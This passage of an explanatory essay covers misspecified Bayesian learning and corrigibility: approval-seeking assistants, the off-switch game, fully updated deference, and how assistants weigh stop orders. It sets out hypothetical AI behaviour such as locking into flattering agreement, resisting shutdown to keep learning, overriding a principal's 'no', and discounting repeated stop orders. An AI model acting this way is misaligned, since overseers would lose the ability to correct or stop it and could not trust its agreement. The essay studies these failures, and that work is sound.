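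While D is negative, the assistant is honest, and D moves away from zero with probability 0.8 and towards it with probability 0.2. The chance of ever returning to zero from −1 is 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, so each time D reaches −1, the assistant has a 3/4 chance of staying honest forever.

When D is zero, the coin decides. Half the time the assistant agrees, and D rises with probability 0.6. Half the time it is honest, and D rises with probability 0.2. Overall D rises with probability 0.4 and falls with probability 0.6. From zero, the assistant therefore goes on to agree for good without coming back with probability 0.4 × 1/3 = 2/15, and goes on to be honest for good with probability 0.6 × 3/4 = 9/20. Otherwise D returns to zero and everything starts again. The chance that agreeing wins in the end is

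(2/15) ÷ (2/15 + 9/20) = 8/35, or about 23%.

Nearly a quarter of such assistants would agree with their principals forever, even though honesty gets a third more approval than agreement. If the principals approved of honesty 95% of the time, about 14% of the assistants would still agree forever.

### How much honesty it takes to change the assistant's mind

Suppose an assistant has settled on agreeing, and the principal then orders it to give honest corrections for a while. The assistant complies but learns only from the approval it gets. After n rounds of agreeing, D is typically about 0.2n. Each honest trial lowers D by 0.6 on average, since 80% of the trials count for honesty and 20% for agreeing, so it takes more than about n/3 honest trials to bring D below zero. After 300 rounds of agreeing, the principal would have to insist on honesty for about 100 rounds in a row. If they stopped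 after 80, the assistant would most likely go back to agreeing.

A designer might instead build in the trials by making the assistant give an honest correction in some share of rounds, chosen at random, whatever it believes. While the assistant favours agreeing, each trial lowers D by 0.6 on average, and each ordinary round raises it by 0.2. These effects cancel when a quarter of rounds are trials. The table shows the results for shares above and below a quarter. Its last column comes from the same gambler's-ruin calculation as before.

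| Share of rounds with a forced honest trial | Best-fitting θ while the assistant favours agreeing | Average change in D per round | Chance of favouring agreement for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | +0.20 | 23% |
| 10% | 0.56 | +0.12 | 15% |
| 20% | 0.52 | +0.04 | 5% |
| 30% | 0.48 | −0.04 | 0% |

With honest trials in 10% of rounds, fewer assistants get stuck agreeing, but the trials don't correct those that do. If D has reached 20, the chance that it ever returns to zero is below 1%. With trials in 30% of rounds, every assistant eventually becomes permanently honest. This can be slow, because the assistant still agrees in the other 70% of rounds and keeps collecting evidence that favours agreeing. After 100 rounds of agreeing, 33 honest trials in a row would undo the accumulated evidence, but with trials in only 30% of rounds it takes about 500 more rounds, 150 of them honest.

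A learner with a correct model class can also get stuck if it doesn't experiment. Suppose the assistant kept separate estimates for agreement and honesty, with a uniform prior for each. If the principal disapproved of its first honest correction, its estimate for honesty would drop to 1/3, and it might agree from then on. But any steady share of honest trials, even 1%, would eventually bring that estimate up to 0.8. Fudenberg and colleagues note that a correctly specified learner's chance of settling on a wrong action also goes to zero as the learner becomes more patient. A few honest trials do less to correct the assistant with the single number θ, because it also counts everything it has learned from agreeing as evidence about honesty.

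Many practical learners experiment by Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws one model at random from its posterior each round and acts as if that model were true. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, analysed this method for two actions and two models. If the models recommend different actions, and each fits the data from its own recommended action better than the other model does, the learner settles on one of them, and which one depends partly on chance. It may well settle on the model that recommends the worse action, and its losses then grow in proportion to time.

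Thompson sampling leads the assistant to experiment less as the posterior narrows. In the approval model, an assistant with a uniform prior that has agreed for 100 rounds and received approval in 60 of them would try honesty in about 2% of rounds. After 400 rounds with the same approval rate, it would try honesty in fewer than one round in 10,000, far below the 25% it would need.

### A learner with only one place to settle

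The assistant in the approval model has a good equilibrium and usually reaches it, but some misspecified learners have only a bad one. Esponda and Pouzo describe a model of overconfidence, based on work by Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, that one can adapt to the household assistant. Suppose the assistant cooks dinner every evening and the principal rates the meal. The average rating is (α + a)θ, where α is the quality the assistant achieves without special effort, a is its extra effort, and θ is how much the principal values quality. Each rating also includes noise with a standard deviation of 1. The assistant chooses its effort to maximize the rating minus a penalty of a²/2 for that effort.

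The true values are α = 1 and θ = 1, but the assistant is certain that its skill, α, is 2 and tries to learn θ. At effort a, an extra unit of effort raises the rating by θ and costs a, so the best effort is a = θ. An assistant that knew θ would therefore choose an effort of 1, however wrong it was about its skill.

Suppose it starts out believing that θ = 1. It makes an effort of 1 and expects an average rating of (2 + 1) × 1 = 3, but the ratings average 2. Since it never doubts its skill, it concludes that the principal doesn't care much about quality and lowers its estimate of θ to 2/3. It then makes less effort, gets lower ratings, and lowers the estimate again. At any steady effort a, the best-fitting θ is

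θ = (1 + a) ÷ (2 + a).

If the assistant revised its estimate using only ratings from its latest level of effort, the estimates would run 1, 0.667, 0.625, 0.619 and so on. A Bayesian assistant also uses ratings from earlier evenings, so it moves more slowly towards the same value. It settles where its effort matches its estimate, a = (1 + a)/(2 + a), which simplifies to a² + a = 1. The only positive solution is about 0.618.

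The assistant's effort and estimate both settle at 0.618 instead of 1. Performance falls only slightly, with the average rating minus the cost of effort dropping from 1.5 to about 1.43. The error about the principal's values is much larger, as the assistant underestimates how much the principal cares about quality by 38%. A different starting belief would not help, because there is no other equilibrium. The assistant would have done better not to learn, since its original belief about θ was correct.

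Whether the learner's actions worsen its estimate of θ depends on whether it overestimates or underestimates its skill. The error in θ shrinks as effort rises, because skill then accounts for less of the result. At an effort of 8, the best-fitting θ would be 0.9. An overconfident learner makes less effort when results fall short of its predictions, which makes its estimate worse. If the assistant instead assumed its skill was 0.5, results would exceed its predictions, and it would overestimate θ and work harder. The extra effort would partly correct the estimate, which would settle at about 1.28.

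*How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?* (Marray, Krishna and Tang, 2020) describes learning as self-defeating for overconfident people and self-correcting for underconfident ones. The researchers tested the theory by giving subjects wrongly marked tests and measuring how the subjects learned about the marker's accuracy. They found no effect in underconfident subjects.

### Wrong models that predict perfectly

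In both examples, the wrong model predicts the data the learner sees as well as the true model would, so the KL divergence is zero. The assistant that always agrees expects approval 60% of the time and gets it. The overconfident cook expects an average rating of (2 + 0.618) × 0.618, or 1.618, which equals the true average of (1 + 0.618) × 1. As long as the assistant's behaviour stays the same, its records contain no evidence that its model is wrong.

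A self-confirming equilibrium requires a perfect match of this kind, so beliefs may be wrong only about what would follow from actions nobody takes. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) explains that Berk–Nash equilibrium requires only the smallest available divergence, even if it is not zero. For example, if the assistant considered only θ = 0.7 and θ = 0.1, agreeing and honesty would both still be equilibria. An assistant that always agreed would expect 70% approval and keep getting 60%.

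Esponda and Pouzo give an example in which the mismatch is much larger. An instructor sees a student's first performance, praises or criticises it, and then sees a second one. The two performances are unrelated, but the instructor believes that the second equals the first plus some effect of the feedback and some noise. Better performances tend to follow poor ones, and worse performances tend to follow good ones, whatever the instructor says, so the instructor concludes that criticism helps and praise harms.

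In this example, the instructor incurs a penalty for insincere feedback, proportional to how far the performance was from average. If the penalty is twice that distance in standard deviations, the instructor ends up criticising about 81% of performances, including many above-average ones. Anyone who checked the records would see that first performances do not predict second ones at all, but none of the instructor's models allows for that.

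The forced honest trials would also reveal a mismatch between expected and actual approval. With trials in 10% of rounds, an assistant that favours agreeing settles on θ = 0.56 and expects approval for 44% of its honest corrections, but gets it for 80%. Bayes' rule alone, however, would not lead the assistant to doubt the whole model class.

Sometimes several explanations predict the learner's data equally well. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) shows that a learner with a smooth prior over a continuous range of models may still become nearly certain of one of them. In Jin's example, a worker with a stalled career might have no ability, or might have some ability that unfavourable circumstances exactly cancel out. The first explanation requires one quantity to take an exact value, and the second requires two.

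Many more models nearly fit the data under the first explanation, so Bayes' rule favours it, and the odds in its favour grow with the square root of the amount of data. This growth is far slower than the exponential growth in Berk's theorem, but it has no limit. An able worker in the wrong job would become ever more certain of having no ability, and would see no point in looking for another job.

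## The view that a misspecified learner keeps changing course

A learner with a wrong model class keeps changing its action if each action produces evidence in favour of another. Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, showed this with a seller whose price never settles, and Esponda and Pouzo work through the example numerically. By contrast, an assistant can get stuck agreeing with its principal because agreeing produces evidence in favour of agreeing.

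### A seller with two prices

The seller can charge 2 or 10. On average, 34 units sell at a price of 2 and 2 units sell at a price of 10, so the low price brings in 68 and the high price only 20. The seller doesn't know this and assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises:

sales = α − β × price + noise, with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5.

The only line through both true averages has α = 42 and β = 4, which the seller has ruled out.

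Suppose the seller always charges 2. The only line in the model class that predicts 34 sales at that price has α = 40 and β = 3. It also predicts 10 sales at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100, so the seller raises the price. If the seller always charges 10, the lines that fit predict between 26.8 and 30 sales at a price of 2. Revenue would then be at least 53 instead of 20, so the seller lowers the price. A learner can only settle on a Berk–Nash equilibrium, and neither price is one, so the seller never settles.

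There is an equilibrium in which the seller uses both prices. If the seller charges 10 on a small share σ of days, the best-fitting line has α = 40 and

β = (3 + 92σ) ÷ (1 + 24σ).

The two prices look equally profitable when 2(α − 2β) = 10(α − 10β), which simplifies to α = 12β. With α = 40, β must be 10/3, and σ is then 1/36. In the long run, the seller charges the high price about one day in 36.

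At this point the seller expects to earn 66.7 at either price. The true figures are 68 and 20, and their average over all days is (35 × 68 + 20)/36, also 66.7. The expected and actual averages match because the best-fitting β makes the errors in sales cancel out when weighted by price. A seller who checked only total revenue would therefore find nothing wrong. With a correct model class, the seller would have settled on the best price.

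### A principal who is hard to please

The approval model behaves in the same way if the principal seldom approves of anything. Suppose they approve of agreement 20% of the time and of honest correction 40% of the time. If the assistant agrees in a share s of rounds, the best-fitting θ is

θ = 0.2 × s + 0.6 × (1 − s).

An assistant that always agrees concludes that θ is 0.2 and expects 80% approval for honesty, so it switches to honesty. One that is always honest concludes that θ is 0.6 and expects 60% approval for agreeing, so it switches back. Xu and colleagues call this alternation a two-cycle. The two actions look equally good only when the assistant estimates θ at 0.5, which requires it to agree in a quarter of rounds. It then earns 35% approval on average, although constant honesty would earn 40%.

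This principal approves of honesty 20 percentage points more often than agreement, as did the principal who approved of them 80% and 60% of the time. The only difference is that this principal approves of both less often. Nearly a quarter of the earlier principal's assistants ended up agreeing permanently, but none of this principal's assistants get stuck.

D is the number of replies in favour of agreeing minus the number in favour of honesty. While D is positive, the assistant agrees, and D falls by an average of 0.6 per round. While D is negative, the assistant is honest, and D rises by an average of 0.2 per round. So D always returns to zero, taking an average of 1.7 rounds from D = 1 and 5 rounds from D = −1.

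With a uniform prior, the assistant's estimate of θ after n rounds is 1/2 + D/(2n + 4). D stays small while n grows, so the estimate approaches one half. The assistant's belief concentrates around that value, but it never stops switching between actions. After 10,000 rounds it is 95% sure that θ lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and it still switches as often as it did after 100.

### Finding the long-run shares

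An equilibrium share is only a candidate for long-run behaviour, and the learner might not approach it. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, give a way to check. After t rounds, an action's share changes according to

new share = old share + (x − old share) ÷ (t + 1),

where x is 1 if the learner takes the action in the next round and 0 if it doesn't. The choice depends on the learner's beliefs, which would normally have to be tracked too. But they proved that after many rounds the posterior gathers on models that fit the shares so far almost as well as any model can, even if the shares are still moving. The shares alone are therefore enough to work out where the shares will go next.

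Because the steps keep shrinking, the path of the shares increasingly resembles a smooth curve. In the approval model, the share of agreement rises when it is below 1/4 and falls when it is above, so it reaches 1/4 from any starting point. The seller's share of high prices reaches 1/36 for the same reason.

The learner can take a long time to change course. If the principal orders the assistant to agree for the first 100 rounds, the share of rounds in which it has agreed starts at 1 and doesn't fall to 1/4 until round 400. The assistant is honest for about 300 rounds in a row, and an observer might think it had settled. A seller who started with 100 days at the high price would then charge the low price for about 3,500 days.

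With three or more actions, even the share of rounds spent on each action may never converge. In another example from Esponda and colleagues, a learner wrongly believes that its actions don't affect the outcomes. Data from the first action make it prefer the second, data from the second make it prefer the third, and data from the third make it prefer the first. The only equilibrium is to take each action a third of the time, but any small imbalance grows, and the shares cycle forever. Each cycle takes more rounds than the last because each new round changes the shares less than the one before.

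Beliefs can't cycle like this if the models differ in only one number and every mix of actions has a single best-fitting model. To cycle, the best-fitting number would have to pass the same value both rising and falling, but its value determines which way it moves. Esponda and colleagues proved that beliefs converge under these conditions, provided there are only finitely many equilibrium values. This is why θ settles at 0.5 while the assistant keeps switching.

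### Which actions can recur

Working out the shares can be hard when there are many actions. In *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*, Esponda and Pouzo (2025) offer a simpler calculation for finding which actions can keep recurring. They start with all the actions and consider every mix of them that the learner could take. Each mix has its best-fitting models, and each belief over those models makes some action look best. They remove every action that never looks best, then repeat the process with the remaining actions until no more drop out. The actions left at the end are called Berk–Nash rationalizable. They include every action that the learner takes infinitely often, and if only one is left, the learner settles on it.

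For the principal who is hard to please, θ can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, so both actions remain possible. If the principal approved of agreement 40% of the time and of honesty 80% of the time, θ would lie between 0.2 and 0.4 whatever mix of the two actions the assistant took. The assistant would eventually stop agreeing and always be honest.

The overconfident cook is an example of repeated elimination. For any mix of efforts, the best-fitting θ is between 0.5 and 1, and the cook's best effort equals θ, so efforts outside that range are eliminated. Efforts between 0.5 and 1 lead to values of θ between 0.6 and 0.667. Those efforts lead to values between 0.615 and 0.625, and the range keeps shrinking until only 0.618 is left. The cook must therefore end up at 0.618 from any starting belief.

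A misspecified learner may never choose the best action. Suppose the assistant can also stay silent, and it knows that the principal approves of silence 45% of the time. Silence is then better than agreement or honesty, which the principal approves of 20% and 40% of the time. But whatever the assistant believes about θ, it expects at least one of those two actions to win approval at least 50% of the time. It therefore never chooses silence and keeps switching between the two worse actions.

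### Patient learners that never stop experimenting

Patience can make a learner less likely to settle. *Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) gives an example with three actions in which a short-sighted learner's beliefs converge but a patient learner's do not.

For example, suppose a household assistant can serve tea, coffee or water, and its principal's ratings vary a lot from evening to evening. Its tea model predicts an average rating of 10 for tea and 0 for coffee, and its coffee model predicts the reverse. Both models correctly predict an average of 6 for water. Tea and coffee actually both average 4.

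A short-sighted assistant that gives each model a probability of one half expects an average rating of 5 from tea or coffee, so it serves water. The ratings for water don't help it tell the models apart, so it keeps serving water every evening, which happens to be the best it can do.

A sufficiently patient assistant serves tea or coffee instead, because it thinks a few evenings of lower ratings will show which drink averages 10. But tea's average of 4 is closer to the coffee model's prediction of 0 than to the tea model's prediction of 10, so serving tea favours the coffee model. Serving coffee favours the tea model in the same way. If one of the models were true, evidence for it would build up and the experiment would end. Here the assistant keeps switching between the drinks, always expecting to learn soon which one averages 10.

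### Learners that act on a sampled model

Thompson sampling, which chooses actions using random draws from the posterior, can also keep a learner switching. Dai and colleagues analysed a case with two models. The learner becomes certain of one model if data from both actions favour it. If each model recommends an action that produces data against that model, the learner's belief never converges, and its stable long-run distribution covers the whole range between 0 and 1. The learner then takes both actions in a positive share of rounds, so its losses grow in proportion to time.

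They apply this to a seller who misjudges how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose true average sales are 15 − 2 × price. The seller considers a high-demand model, 12 − price, and a low-demand model, 8 − price. The best price is 6 under the first and 4 under the second.

| Price | Sales in the high-demand model | Sales in the low-demand model | True sales | Model the data favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
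| 6 (best under high demand) | 6 | 2 | 3 | Low demand |
| 4 (best under low demand) | 8 | 4 | 7 | High demand |

By symmetry, the seller charges each price half the time. Dai and colleagues found that this can happen only if the seller underestimates how strongly sales respond to price. Nyarko's seller makes this mistake, considering only slopes up to 3.5 when the true slope is 4. A seller who overestimates the response settles on a single price.

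This kind of switching does not depend much on Thompson sampling, because the models and the truth determine which model an action's data favour. Dai and colleagues point out that any posterior-based rule that always gives both actions some probability will push beliefs back towards the middle in such a case.

Permanent switching among many models is much less likely. The learner can keep switching among all of them only if some mix of beliefs balances the evidence between them. If the evidence is random and equally likely to point either way, the chance that such a mix exists is 2^(1 − m) for m models, which is 1 in 2 for two models and 1 in 512 for ten. Usually the learner drops most models and either settles on one or keeps switching among a few.

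### Why changing course is not the same as correcting

A learner that keeps switching at least avoids lock-in. The table compares the average results of the learners described above with what they would get by always taking one action.

| Learner | Average result | Always taking the best action | Always taking the worst action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyarko's seller | 66.7 | 68 | 20 |
| Assistant choosing between agreement and honesty | 35% | 40% | 20% |
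| Patient assistant serving drinks | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Seller using Thompson sampling | 23 | 28 | 18 |

Nyarko's seller loses only about 2% of the possible revenue, but the patient assistant does as badly as if it had got stuck on tea.

Switching also produces data on both actions. Anyone reading the assistant's records could see that honesty earned twice as much approval as agreement, but the assistant can't, because it uses a single number for both actions. It ends up certain that the principal has no preference between the two, and it returns to agreeing whenever honesty has fallen short of its expectations often enough.

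Orders from the principal only delay the rounds of agreement. If the principal insists on honesty for 100 rounds, D rises by about 20, since most honest replies still meet with disapproval. Once the assistant is free to choose, it agrees for about 33 rounds in a row.

Forced honest trials fail for the same reason. With the more generous principal, forcing trials in 30% of rounds eventually made every assistant honest. With the less generous principal, the assistant agrees more often in the other rounds, so its overall share of agreement stays at a quarter. The share falls only if more than 75% of rounds are forced trials, and by then the assistant agrees in nearly every round where it is free to choose.

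### What makes a learner settle or cycle

A learner can settle on an action if the data from that action make it look best, and it keeps switching if the data from every action make some other action look better. In the approval model, which of these happens depends on how generous the principal is.

Whether the learner settles also depends on how finely it can adjust. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) proved that beliefs and actions converge in a class of problems where both the actions and the unknown quantity vary continuously and a single number summarizes the learner's beliefs. Dai and colleagues note that a seller who misjudges how buyers respond to price can cycle when considering only two models but settle when considering a continuous range of them.

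The seller from the Thompson sampling example would settle on one price if they could charge any price, considered every demand curve of the form ω − price, and always charged the price that looked best. At price p, true sales are 15 − 2p, so the seller infers that ω is 15 − p. The best price under that model is ω/2, so the price settles where p = (15 − p)/2, which is 5. The seller then expects to sell 5 units and does, so they keep both the price and the wrong model. They earn 25 a day, which is slightly more than the 23 from switching between two prices but less than the roughly 28 they would earn at a price of 3.75.

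## The view that uncertainty about values keeps the learner open to correction

The sellers and assistants described so far act first and learn from what happens. A learner that is unsure what its principal wants could also ask before acting, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that its uncertainty gives it a reason to do so. If they are right, a value learner would accept correction without a rule requiring it to obey.

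### The off-switch game

Stuart Russell argues that a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised the off-switch game to find out whether a robot that is unsure of the goal has the same reason.

The robot is considering a single action, which is worth U to its principal. The principal knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act without consulting the principal, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the principal to either allow it or switch the robot off.

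A rational principal lets the action go ahead if U is at least 0 and otherwise switches the robot off. Deferring is therefore worth whichever is larger, U or 0. For every possible U, this is at least as good as acting and at least as good as switching off, so it is also at least as good on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

where E is the average under the robot's belief. If the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative, deferring is strictly better. For a robot that would otherwise have acted, the gain is the probability that U is negative times the average loss in those cases.

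Only the averaging depends on the robot's belief. Deferring to a principal who knows U and makes no mistakes never lowers the value the principal actually gets, even if the robot's model is badly wrong. A wrong model can, however, remove the robot's reason to defer.

The robot's reason to defer also depends on the principal's choice being connected to U. If the switch went off at random, the robot could do at least as well by choosing for itself between acting and switching off.

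Russell (2022) bases a general proposal on this idea in *If We Succeed*. Engineers normally give a machine a fixed, known objective, which Russell argues will become untenable in real applications because people can't specify their objectives completely and correctly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes three principles instead. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) restate them in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

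### How much deferring is worth

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example of Russell's in which an assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its principal. It thinks the booking's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between −a and b, with b greater than a. Booking without asking is worth the midpoint, (b − a)/2. If the assistant asks, the principal approves with probability b/(a + b), and an approved booking is worth b/2 on average. The gain from asking is therefore

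b²/(2(a + b)) − (b − a)/2 = a²/(2(a + b)).

For a range from −40 to 60, booking at once is worth 10 and asking is worth 18, a gain of 8. For a range from −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, a gain of only 0.5.

The gain from asking is never negative, but the burden of interrupting the principal can easily outweigh it. If an interruption lowers the payoff by 1, the assistant should ask in the first case and book without asking in the second. For any range 100 wide and the same penalty, it asks only if it thinks there is more than a 14% chance that the principal would dislike the hotel.

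The gain from asking shrinks very quickly as the assistant learns. Suppose its belief about U is a bell curve centred on 10 with a standard deviation of 10, which makes the gain 0.83. Four times as much evidence would typically halve the standard deviation and reduce the gain to 0.04. Sixteen times the original amount would reduce it to 0.00002. A misspecified assistant's belief can narrow just as fast around a wrong value, so the assistant may stop asking while it still needs correction.

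*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites Freedman and Gleave's 2022 finding that the original results hold only if feedback is free. Benavoli and colleagues analysed a version of the game in which the robot learns from the principal's stated preferences and no message is free. In that version, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational principal.

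A designer could try to prevent this by keeping the robot permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated robots that got a noisy estimate of U and were more or less confident in it than they should have been. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty was exactly right. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger reason to defer but lowered the value it produced, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

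### Principals who make mistakes

A robot also has less reason to defer if its principal sometimes makes the wrong choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. For a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they showed that the gain from deferring is

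σ² × (average slope of the principal's approval curve) − |μ| × (probability that the principal overrules the robot).

The approval curve gives the probability that the principal allows the action at each value of U. The second term is the loss the interruptions would cause if they were unrelated to U. The first term offsets this loss if the principal's choices follow U closely and the robot is unsure enough of U. This term is zero for a robot that is certain of U, so such a robot defers only to a principal it believes never errs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped the bell curve and the specific rule for the principal's errors, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

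Even rare mistakes can be enough to stop a confident robot from asking. Neth supposes that the principal's answer is wrong with probability ε, perhaps because the assistant mishears or because the principal is lying or self-deceived. For the range from −10 to 90, asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, and booking at once is better if ε is above about 1.2%. The same calculation for any range gives a threshold of

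ε = a²/(a² + b²).

For the range from −40 to 60, this is about 31%. An unsure assistant will therefore defer even to a very unreliable principal, while a confident assistant will defer only to a nearly perfect one.

Neth points out that an assistant that defers gathers information but also gives up the option of ignoring the answer. With ε at 2%, the assistant's best action after hearing a "no" would be to book anyway. Whether booking anyway is reasonable depends on the assistant's prior, and the game was supposed to spare designers from having to get its beliefs about values right in advance.

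Neth's other objection is that the robot might not value information at all. The usual argument that free information never hurts is a theorem Good proved in 1967, which assumes the agent maximizes expected value and is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, or that use ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers, sometimes prefer to avoid free information. Exact Bayesian updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a sensible robot should not be certain that it will update correctly.

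This objection doesn't affect the simplest form of the game. If the principal never errs and the robot has to accept their decision, deferring is never worse than not deferring, whatever U is, so even a very cautious robot has no reason to avoid it. Neth notes that aversion to information matters when the robot hears the answer and then decides for itself, and that misleading answers matter when the principal's decision takes effect automatically.

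A principal can also seem unreliable when nothing is wrong with their judgement. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers people who have to choose between options they can't compare. They may choose one option today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes people can rank every pair of options will treat this as error, and will then have less reason to defer to them.

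Garber and colleagues found that a robot may be right not to defer even if its principal is perfectly rational. In their example, the principal's computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and an assistant has obtained code to delete some files. The code is either old or modern, and all four combinations of version and code are equally likely. Only the principal knows the version, and only the assistant knows which kind of code it has.

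| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the principal should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. This policy yields 1 on average, but the assistant can get 7/4 by running old code without asking and asking only about modern code.

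Garber and colleagues show that giving the principal more information, or the robot less, can counterintuitively make the robot defer less often. However, if one of them knows everything the other knows, that one can safely make all the decisions.

### Fully updated deference

The off-switch game ends after one decision, and the principal's answer is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this possibility into an objection to the whole approach.

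The article describes an AI that considers three goals equally likely to be the right one. No outcome is good for all three. The AI starts to pursue the first goal, sees its programmers reaching for the shutdown button, and concludes that the first goal is wrong. It then gives each of the other two a probability of one half.

Suppose achieving the right goal is worth 1 and the wrong one is worth 0. Pursuing either remaining goal, or half of each, is then worth 0.5 on average. If the programmers would achieve a value of 0.7 by themselves, the AI should let them shut it down.

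But the AI can also avoid the shutdown, study the programmers until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal. This is worth nearly 1, more than shutting down is worth. The AI can foresee this from the start, so it has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is still very unsure which goal is right.

Making the AI believe that it can never find out the right goal would not keep it open to correction. It defers only because it thinks the programmers' behaviour depends on the right goal, and in that case it can learn the goal by watching them. If it thought no evidence could settle which goal is right, it would act on the average of the remaining goals as if that average were a fixed goal.

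One reply is that an AI that has truly learned its principal's values doesn't need to defer, because shutting it down would make things worse by those values. Russell defended the approach along these lines in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell says that the AI in the objection becomes certain of a terrible goal, which could happen only if its prior gave the true goal zero probability.

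Russell also points out that "keep observing" is an action the AI could propose to its principal. Unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless, an unsure AI has a reason to ask first. If the AI settled on values that differed from the true ones by only 0.1%, people would probably still be much better off than without its help.

Yudkowsky answers that the AI stops asking once it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. He also expects that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would leave the AI with values very far from the true ones. The blog concludes that the disagreement depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that can't be corrected.

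The reply therefore depends on the model class containing the true values, or something close enough to them. If it doesn't, the AI's beliefs still usually concentrate on the best-fitting wrong model, and its uncertainty disappears. It then has as little reason to ask as an AI that has learned the truth, and it can't tell from its own calculations whether the values it has learned are the true ones. Russell is right that the objection needs a prior that excludes the truth, but a misspecified learner has such a prior, so its uncertainty makes it defer only until it has finished learning.

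Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* proposes that the AI would instead need to treat its whole method of inferring values as possibly wrong, and not just average over that possibility as one more uncertainty. The article describes this kind of doubt as hard to formalize.

### How the assistant interprets an order to stop

A principal who sees that something is wrong can keep telling the assistant to stop. If the assistant treats those orders only as evidence, their effect depends on what it already believes.

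Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.0001 to its current action being harmful. It thinks the principal errs 1% of the time, so it expects an order to stop with probability 0.99 if the action is harmful and 0.01 if it is harmless. Each order multiplies the odds of harm by 99. One order raises the probability of harm to about 1%, two raise it to about 50%, and three raise it to about 99%.

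The number of orders needed to stop the assistant also depends on the stakes. If the action is worth 1 when harmless and −1,000 when harmful, one order is enough. If it is worth only −10 when harmful, it takes two.

The calculation treats each order as independent evidence. If the assistant instead thinks there is a 1% chance that the principal is confused and will keep making the same mistake, repeating the order adds no evidence, and the probability of harm stays at 1%.

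If the assistant gives harm a probability of zero, no number of orders can raise that probability. It will infer that the principal has made a long series of mistakes.

An assistant with a wrong model can resist correction nearly as much even if it doesn't rule out harm. Under the 0.3 model, the principal doesn't want the shop assistant's purchases. When the principal approves half of them, the assistant's evidence for the 0.6 model over the 0.3 model grows by an average of 0.067 nats a day. Suppose the principal then needs to save money and orders the assistant to stop buying. If the order is 99 times as likely under the 0.3 model as under the 0.6 model, it provides ln 99, or about 4.6 nats, of evidence for the 0.3 model.

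| Days of answers before the first stop order | Typical evidence for the 0.6 model, in nats | Stop orders needed to make 0.3 the more probable model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 67 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 668 | 146 |

The number of orders grows in proportion to how long the assistant has been learning. By then the principal may be right every time, but the assistant has years of data that appear to show otherwise.

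### Which robots obey

Milli and colleagues studied how often robots with right and wrong models follow orders. In their simulations, each action has ten features, and its value is a weighted sum of them. The principal knows the weights and usually orders the best action. The robot estimates the weights from the orders and then takes the action with the highest estimated value.

If the robot's model leaves out some of the features the principal cares about, the robot obeys less often than it should, and it can do worse than a robot that blindly follows every order. If the model includes unnecessary features, the robot obeys more often than it would with the right model, and it still learns to outperform blind obedience. A plausible explanation is that more features give the robot more ways to make sense of an order, so fewer orders look like mistakes.

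Some orders reflect preferences that no weights the robot can consider would produce. Suppose a household robot describes tea only by its strength and assumes that the principal prefers either stronger tea or weaker tea. No weight on strength makes medium tea better than both weak and strong tea, so the principal could order medium tea every evening without giving the robot a reason to prefer it.

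Whether the robot obeys also depends on how it estimates the weights. A robot that uses maximum likelihood follows the principal's first order whenever the ordered action would be best under some possible weights. Milli and colleagues proved that no other robot that acts on an estimate of the weights is more likely to obey that order. A fully Bayesian robot may disregard the order because of its prior.

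Assuming the wrong noise level can also change how a Bayesian robot responds to orders, although it doesn't affect the maximum-likelihood robot's actions. If the assistant that gave harm a probability of 0.0001 thought the principal erred 10% of the time instead of 1%, it would need five stop orders instead of three to judge harm more likely than not.

Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few. They also propose a test for missing features, and a robot that fails it becomes obedient. Maximum likelihood guards against a bad prior and a wrong noise level, but it can't help a robot that lacks a feature the principal cares about.

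### A stop that does not depend on beliefs

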